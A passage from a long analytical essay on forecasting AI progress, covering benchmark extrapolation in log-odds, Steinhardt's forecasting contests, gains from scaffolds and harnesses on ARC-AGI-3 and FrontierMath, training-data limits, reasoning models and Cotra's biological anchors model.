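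The median forecast was that 27% of the group with language models would succeed, but only 5.2% did. For the group with only the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Four or five people succeeded in each group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The forecasters had therefore overestimated both how much AI would help and what novices could do without it. The second error was about the starting point. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, while the superforecasters' medians were 16% and 8%.

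After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Anyone who had concluded from the virology test that experts always underestimate AI, and so raised the forecasts for the trial, would have made them less accurate.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Even with the right starting point, a forecaster has to decide what "the same rate of progress" means. The obvious choice, adding the same number of percentage points to a benchmark score each year, can mislead because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100% and a benchmark usually mixes easy problems with hard ones. A model that improves steadily will solve few problems at first, then many in quick succession, then few additional ones when only the hardest are left.

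Log-odds often fit this pattern better. If p is the score as a fraction, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 1 each year takes the score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, so equal steps in log-odds become smaller and smaller steps in percentage points near the top. The same thing happens near the bottom. Todd says that he had not fully appreciated this in his early forecasts: on a log curve, a jump from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and he had been treating it more like one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the three jumps are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. A plain logarithm works about as well for low scores, but it has no upper limit, and a score of 60% would eventually double to 120%.

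Extending a trend in percentage points can give a very different forecast from extending it in log-odds, as FrontierMath shows. The best score was 2% late in 2024, before o3, and 40.7% a year later. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could extend this trend nine months in either way. In percentage points, three-quarters of the year's 38.7-point gain is about 29 points, which gives a forecast of about 70%. In log-odds, the score rose by 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38. Adding three-quarters of that gain, or 2.64, gives 2.26, which is a score of about 91%.

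But o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who measures the year's progress from 24% gets much lower estimates, and the choice of scale hardly changes them. OpenAI reported the 24% figure itself. Epoch AI's highest recorded score for o3 was 18.7%, so the table includes a version with that number.

| Score taken as the start of the year | Forecast for September 2026, straight line | Forecast for September 2026, log-odds |
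|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 18.7%, o3 in Epoch AI's tests | 57% | 61% |
| 24%, o3 in OpenAI's tests | 53% | 55% |

Todd gives the September 2026 score as 94%, compared with the forecast of 55%. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark's maintainers corrected many of its problems in June 2026 and Todd does not say which version he means. If some of the old errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, the correction alone would have raised scores. But it would have to account for 39 points for the forecast to have been right.

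In this example the starting point matters more than the scale. Moving the starting point from 2% to 24% lowers the log-odds forecast by 36 points, while switching scales changes the forecast that starts at 24% by only two points. The older score also gives the better forecast, even though old figures caused trouble on revenue, because here the forecaster uses it to estimate the rate of progress. The current level should still come from the newest score available, but the rate should come from a period long enough to include the occasional leap. A forecaster who starts just after o3 leaves out the largest leap of the period. Still, one good result from two data points doesn't prove that log-odds will work next time.

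### Expecting a return to the older trend

Many measures of AI progress began rising faster in 2024, so forecasters in early 2025 had to guess whether the faster rate would last. Todd says that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends, but that progress stayed on the new one. He also says he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

The error from assuming a growth rate between two trends grows with time. A one-hour time horizon would reach about 11 hours in two years if it doubled every seven months, and 64 hours if it doubled every four. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of five and a half months will expect about 21 hours. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of three if the faster trend continues, and too high by a factor of two if the older, slower one returns.

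Her caution has some basis, because a short run of fast results may be partly luck, in which case the next results will tend to be slower. But that argument weakens as more results come in, or if the change has a known cause, such as new methods of training models to reason. Stating only a median is also a problem. If either trend might hold, the outcome will probably be near 11 or near 64, and a forecast of 21 matches neither. A wide range, or separate probabilities for the two trends, would be more informative.

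The opposite error is to treat the latest jump as the new rate. Epoch AI reports that the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% below the eventual result before o3 came out and around 10% above it afterwards. The news made the forecasts more accurate, but respondents overcorrected slightly. Epoch AI's own analyst overcorrected more, expecting in May 2025 that the score would pass 50% by the end of the year and thinking even 75% not unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle most graduate problems ought to have scored close to 75%. But the levels did not reliably predict which problems a model could solve, partly because models can guess some answers from an informal argument.

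Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. He says only one might prove too optimistic, his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026.

### Steinhardt's contests

Forecasters had run into the same difficulties a few years earlier. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. About 60 to 70 participants predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

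| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% chance. On MATH, the best score when the contest began was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had found that forecast surprisingly high, but models almost reached it three years early.

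The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier. No choice of scale would have helped much, because few models had been tested on the benchmark and there was hardly a trend to extend.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which was just beginning when Minerva appeared, also had an outdated starting point. In their first round of forecasts, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, when Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. The domain experts forecast much higher scores. Steinhardt suggests that they may have heard about Minerva in time, so some of their early lead on AI could have come from newer information.

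Forecasters who had taken the first year's surprise into account did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, below the roughly 74% that Steinhardt calculated was already achievable by combining two published methods.

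Besides using the trend, he listed ways developers might improve the MATH score, such as more training data or better prompts, and guessed how many points each would add. His guesses added up to about 14 points, and by his count the actual gain was 18. He later found that he had named most of the right causes but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Two questions are a small sample, but listing the causes let him identify a specific mistake, which extrapolating from past scores would not have done.

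### Where a trend is little help

The SWE-Bench Verified forecasts show how predictions can go wrong when benchmark scores near the top of their curve. Some respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve, and that AI companies were working hard on this one in particular. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%.

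One possible reason is that the real ceiling was below 100%, for instance because some problems were flawed. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of its problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined. Replacing 1 − p in the formula with c − p, where c is the highest possible score, accounts for a lower ceiling. The rise from o3's 71.7% to 80.9% then counts as 1.04 with a ceiling of 87%, but 0.51 with a ceiling of 100%. The apparent slowdown could therefore have been steady progress towards a lower limit. But nobody knew the ceiling in advance, and later models may solve problems that earlier ones could not.

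The difficulty is worse at the bottom of the curve. A score of 0% has no log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and a straight line through a series of zeros predicts zero forever. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but badly for tasks that it can't do or does very poorly. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from this second group, so he thinks forecasters who only extend current abilities will greatly underestimate AI's impact.

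Erdil's evidence is mostly historical. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, shortly before systems that learn from data made that assumption obsolete. Economists later described AI as a technology for making predictions, before systems that write text and produce images arrived. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images.

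The benchmark results fit Erdil's argument reasonably well. Scores on MATH and FrontierMath both started in single figures and then rose by more than 20 points in one step. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models could already solve most of the problems, the forecasters were off by only seven points. But three benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and Erdil chose his historical examples knowing how they had turned out.

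For tasks at the bottom of the curve, Erdil would start from how much computation the human brain uses. By his estimates, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life. The largest AI training runs have already passed that total, but developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and that AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He assumes that the discovery is equally likely at each further tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 steps, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

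This avoids the problem of extending a line from zero, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that every tenfold step is equally likely, and there is no data to support it. Forecasters can check a FrontierMath forecast within a year and learn from the result, but they can't check Erdil's estimate before 2030, and even then either outcome would be compatible with a 10% forecast.

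## Gains from tools, surrounding software and many agents

Benchmark trends usually describe models, but people seldom use a model on its own. They use it inside a scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and controls what text it receives next. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. A forecast that correctly predicts a model's performance can therefore still misjudge what people can do with it.

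### How the same model gains ability

A language model turns text into more text. A scaffold treats some of that output as commands, such as "run this program" or "search for this paper", carries them out and sends the results back to the model. ReAct, one of METR's two main scaffolds, does little more than repeat this cycle.

Tools help because ordinary software is much better than a language model at some kinds of work. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. On a problem about geometric tilings, the system rewrote the core of the question as a set of true-or-false conditions and ran a standard program that looks for a way to satisfy them all. The Gemini models on their own could run code but could not easily develop a larger program. They tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was far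 harder.

Memory matters because a model retains nothing between requests except what the scaffold sends back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines a low score by GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The official scaffold deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, summarised them, a method called "compaction". On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

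A scaffold can also run a model many times and pick the best answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. But the scaffold still has to identify a correct answer, which is easier for a program with tests than for a business plan.

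Attempts by the same model also tend to fail on the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the hardest part of FrontierMath, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch AI's own scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run, and four of them were the same, so it solved eight different problems in total. If its successes had been randomly distributed across the problems, the two runs would have had about one solved problem in common and about eleven in total.

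Finally, a scaffold can divide work among several agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions. In Google DeepMind's system, a coordinator agent agrees on goals with the user and starts a workstream for each. Every workstream has its own coordinator, which calls on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents look for mistakes. The agents share files, so one workstream can use code from another. On a combinatorics problem, the reviewers caught logical errors similar to those single models had made, and the system corrected them before answering.

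### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score using a new technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C.

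Toolformer, for example, was a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved performance as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The table gives some of the other estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
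|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on several benchmarks | About the same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that divides up a task and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
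| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data, then taking the most common of many answers | More than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | More than 64 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Gains of this size can equal years of growth in training computation. If developers quadrupled training computation every year, for example, they would need about two years to match a gain of 20.

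A gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the computation, because more training usually helps with many tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on other researchers' published results, which often allowed only a lower bound. They say that they do not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gain can also depend on the size of the model. Step-by-step prompting, for example, typically helped larger models more.

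These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without prompting, so applying a ninefold gain for step-by-step prompting to a model from 2026 would make no sense. No newer set of compute-equivalent estimates appears to exist. More recent evidence mostly consists of the same model's scores in different scaffolds.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

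ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest recent comparison. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself during a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

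| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort, so more computation can't explain the gap. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

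Whether this counts as a gain from the scaffold depends on which setup is the baseline. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its products, so from a customer's point of view the Standard harness removes it. ARC Prize wants a simple interface that is the same for every company, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through it. The Provider Adapter result is probably more useful for forecasting what customers will be able to do, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models.

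Many people compared scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that the widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain for two models released in the same year.

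By a rough calculation, switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort raised the log-odds of its score by 3.7. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raised them by 3.0. In OpenAI's July experiment, which used different games, retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's log-odds by only 1.4. These figures are imprecise because log-odds exaggerate small differences near 100%, but they suggest that forecasters can't assume a harness will help the next model as much as it helped the last.

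### Google's system for mathematicians

The Google DeepMind system shows what a more elaborate scaffold can add. In a test published in May 2026, it solved 23 of 48 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, or 48%, a higher score than any AI system Epoch AI had evaluated until then, including the best single models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which most of the system's agents used, had scored 19%. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but missed two that at least one other had. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, which the developers could not see.

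The rise from 19% to 48% is not all due to better organisation. Epoch AI's usual scaffold limits how much text a model can produce. It also stops any Python calculation after 30 seconds, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* shows. Google DeepMind's system had no limit on text, used its own tools and could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. It could also call on Gemini Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning system than the base model. The test therefore does not show how much of the gain came from dividing up the work and how much from using more resources on each problem.

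The benchmark may understate what the system can do, because the developers designed the system to work with a mathematician but allowed no human input after the initial question during the test. One early user, Semon Rezchikov, discussed a research question with the coordinator and supplied relevant papers. The system then produced a lemma that essentially settled the question and withstood careful checking. Rezchikov said that other AI systems had failed with the same prompt, though he did not compare them under controlled conditions.

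### AI copies as an organisation

Some writers expect much larger gains when many AI systems work together. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that forecasters focused too much on a single autonomous machine. He expected general ability to come from a growing collection of AI services, including some that develop new ones. Broad systems would coordinate narrower ones, and developers would pool the experience of many systems. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars could supply millions of miles of driving a day to one central training process. If Drexler is right, people who wait for one model to pass every test could miss the arrival of general AI, because no single system in the collection would need to pass them all.

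The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks even people who expect human-level AI soon underestimate its effects, because they imagine one very clever assistant for each person. A company could instead copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. It could spread the cost of training an expert over thousands of copies, and pass what one copy learned to the others. It could also spend billions of dollars on computation for a single important decision. Automated companies could reproduce themselves reliably, which human companies can't do, so the most successful designs might spread quickly.

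Patel describes a world where AI can already do almost anything a person can, and he gives his essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. His strongest assumption is that copies of an AI would hardly ever misunderstand one another. Google DeepMind's system is a small test of how well agents built on similar models work together, and the results are mixed. Sometimes an agent kept revising a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw, though it remained. In other cases the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with each round. Zheng and colleagues call the false agreement relatively rare, but early users learned to recognise the endless disputes and to trust the output less.

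More copies would not necessarily solve this, because copies that share the same weaknesses may all approve a mistake that an outsider would notice. Patel sees a related limit for companies, which he thinks will still need profits and losses to correct their internal plans. The advantages he describes should therefore appear first where outside checks are easy and reliable, as they are for much programming.

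OpenAI's agents coordinated in large numbers during a test in July 2026. Standard benchmarks provide little evidence of what such groups can do, because most score one model working on one problem at a time.

### When a better scaffold adds little

METR (2026) tested whether its simpler programming scaffolds understate what models can do, compared with the scaffolds that companies put a lot of work into. It measured time horizons at 50% success for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference. When METR randomly resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

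Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks involve no human help. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's computation allowance in case it needed more, but this hardly changed the preliminary result.

The test could have missed a moderate difference between scaffolds. In a separate note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks should be more precise than this estimate, but probably not precise enough to rule out a gain of, say, 30%.

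METR's finding is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 results. All four of METR's scaffolds let the model act, see what happened and continue, whereas ARC Prize compared a harness that preserves the model's reasoning with one that does not. A scaffold seems to matter a great deal when it supplies something the model needs and would otherwise lack, and much less once the model has the basics.

Gains from a scaffold may also fail to transfer between models. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 with Triframe.

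The next model can also make an elaborate scaffold unnecessary. In September 2026, four months after Google DeepMind published its score of 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. The comparison is rough because corrections to the benchmark in June changed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, but these corrections can hardly explain most of a 50-point rise. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's extra features. The public games were probably easier, since Sol's score on them was higher than its official score.

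In these cases the scaffold made a result possible a few months earlier. That matters a lot for a forecast about the end of the year and little for one about 2035. But Astra gained more from OpenAI's features than Sol had, so a better model does not always reduce the value of a scaffold.

### What a forecast question should specify

A question such as "What will be the best score on ARC-AGI-3 by December?" is too vague. It could mean the best score by a model in the Standard harness or by a system of any kind, and for Astra those scores differed by 37 points. The question should name the scaffold, or say that any scaffold counts, and state which tools, how much human help and how many attempts it allows. If a system can make several attempts, the question should also say whether it must choose one answer or gets credit if any of them is right. GPT-5 Pro's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rises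 from 13% to 17% when any correct attempt counts. The question should also specify the benchmark version and any limit on time or money.

Forecasters can also count gains from scaffolds twice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure of models, but METR always tests them inside a scaffold. It originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, a model from 2024, so its scaffolds improved during the period that the trend covers. A forecaster who starts from a horizon of four hours that doubles every four months expects 32 hours after a year. If she then doubles that to 64 hours to allow for better scaffolds, she counts their usual rate of improvement twice, because the trend already includes it. The extra doubling makes sense only if she expects scaffolds to improve faster than before, or if the question allows a much better scaffold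 than METR's.

One remedy is to ask two questions, one about models in a fixed scaffold and one about the best system available within a stated budget. The gap between the answers would show how much forecasters expect scaffolds to add. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labeled results from both of its harnesses, so forecasters could already pair questions this way for ARC-AGI-3.

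## Limits on AI development that were expected to bind

Forecasters who expect AI progress to slow often argue that an input will run out. Between 2022 and early 2025, this argument was mostly about human-written text and the gains from training ever larger models on it. Even if they are right about the input, progress may not slow, because developers may find a substitute.

### The supply of training text

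Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text in existence. The largest training set held about 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling in size about every 16 months. The stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, was about 9 trillion words and grew only 4–5% a year. The paper concluded that developers would almost certainly use all of it before 2027, most likely in 2024. Models might then grow more slowly unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data more efficiently.

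The 2022 forecast of training-set growth was about right, but the estimate of the supply of text was too low. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text that average about 0.8 words), more than the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the supply estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. They also moved the median date for running out of text to 2028, with an 80% chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032.

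Two discoveries account for most of the change. Carefully filtered web text turned out to be better training data than books and papers, which made the supply five times as large. Models could also train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the supply by another two to five. A supply at least ten times as large lasts only four more years, because training sets that double every 16 months grow tenfold in about four and a half years.

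Some people had changed their forecasts because of this limit. *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster who had pushed back the expected date of advanced AI, partly because of worries about data. The forecaster then moved the date earlier, to 2050, partly because of progress on the MATH benchmark.

Nobody outside the companies can say how close the limit is now, since developers of leading models often keep the size of their training sets secret. Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Model-generated text is far cheaper, but models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose the variety of human writing. As of 2024, training on such text had worked best in mathematics,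 programming and games, where a program can check the output.

### Shrinking gains from pretraining

In late 2024 the worry shifted from running out of text to whether larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known believer in scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that discusses his remark, called it premature to declare scaling dead.

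OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to prove the pessimists right. OpenAI had used about ten times as much pretraining computation as for GPT-4, and it charged 10 to 15 times as much for the model as for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 137 for GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and 142 for OpenAI's o1, which had come out two months earlier. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

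But GPT-4 had scored only 126, so the larger run had still brought some improvement. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend, using eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes. Meta released them within eight months, so differences in method should explain little of the difference in their scores. GPT-4.5 did as well as the relation between computation and scores in those models predicted, or slightly better. The trend may not hold exactly for OpenAI's models, but the result suggests that pretraining was working about as well as before and that developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

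### How reasoning models opened another route

The cheaper way was to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Developers start with a pretrained model and many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning before it answers, and the program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model to make the reasoning that led to right answers more likely, and the process repeats.

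Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of text because the model writes its own training material, but it's an inefficient way to learn. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains that a model in pretraining gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets a score only after a whole chain of reasoning. A 10,000-token answer might get one score instead of 10,000. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method needs a pretrained model that can already solve some of the problems.

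A model trained this way can also reason for longer when someone uses it, so developers can improve its answers by using more computation on each question, without training a larger model.

The new training methods at first improved models cheaply because developers had spent so little on training after pretraining. Pretraining had typically taken about 100 times as much computation as all later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with rough figures. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, the new methods could match its performance with a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further.

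Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training computation than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between successive GPT models. GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index, 13 points more than GPT-4.5. The computation estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

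By one estimate, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending would rise from 1% of the pretraining budget to 100% in eight months, and every further increase would be expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this pace could not continue for much more than a year.

Meanwhile, progress had sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it tested.

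Reasoning models probably explain much of this, though perhaps not all. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index, so either the estimated date is a little early or something else had already begun to help. The earlier rate is also uncertain, since Epoch AI advises caution with index values from before 2023. Even so, the critics correctly said that larger pretraining runs had become poor value, but it was a mistake to infer from this that AI would slow down in 2025.

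### Does a substitute always turn up?

Some forecasters see a general pattern here. One person expects a rising curve to keep rising, and a critic replies that whatever is driving it must run out. The critic is often right about that driver, but another takes over and the curve continues, so the cruder argument gives the better forecast. People can study an obstacle in advance, but the solution may not have been invented yet, so careful studies of the known drivers tend to be too pessimistic.

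Developers may find a substitute for a method that stalls, which is a good reason not to treat a list of obstacles as a forecast, but a substitute is not guaranteed. Airliners got much faster until about 1960 and have flown at roughly the same speed ever since, apart from Concorde, which airlines retired in 2003. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helped programs whose work could be divided but did little for the rest. Reinforcement learning might also be a partial substitute, since it works best on tasks that a program can check.

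A substitute can also come late. AI went through two long slumps in funding and interest in the 1970s and 1980s, although chess programs kept improving through them. A five-year pause matters a great deal to someone forecasting the next three years, even if progress later looks smooth on a chart covering half a century.

People probably overestimate how often substitutes appear, because limits that failed to bind make better stories than technologies that stalled. The two AI cases are also weaker evidence than they look, since reasoning models helped with both. A fair test would collect predicted limits from many technologies, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, and count how many of the trends continued. No such count appears to exist for AI.

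The shape of a growth curve is little help in predicting where growth will level off. Growth that will eventually level off looks almost exactly like exponential growth in its early stages, and small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. It seems reasonable to give continued progress a substantial probability even when nobody can identify what will drive it next, but not to treat it as the default for every trend and period.

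### Cotra's computing model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model was mostly right about computing power, the input that got the most attention, but far off on another input that she had hardly studied.

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

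In the model, the date when developers can afford enough computation to train such an AI depends on how much they are willing to spend, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed. The growth of "effective compute" is the growth in spending multiplied by the other two rates.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with later data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The article describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 years at the faster one.

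Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but can't yet measure their progress on an AI that nobody has built. This adjustment made her estimate less accurate, though the reasoning was sensible. Algorithms seem to improve faster at the frontier, where easy gains remain, than on an old task. She had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

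Two years later, Cotra (2022) brought her median forward to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, surprisingly fast progress, and a greater chance that developers could train the AI on short tasks, which would need far less computation than training on tasks that take months to complete. Possible regulation, the huge investment required and the difficulty of turning abilities into economic impact were reasons for later dates. A faster rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved furthest off, was not among the main reasons for the change.

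Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Using a range for each input instead of a single value might have exposed this problem. If Cotra had allowed algorithmic progress to be anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, early dates would have looked much more plausible.

### Supply limits in late 2026

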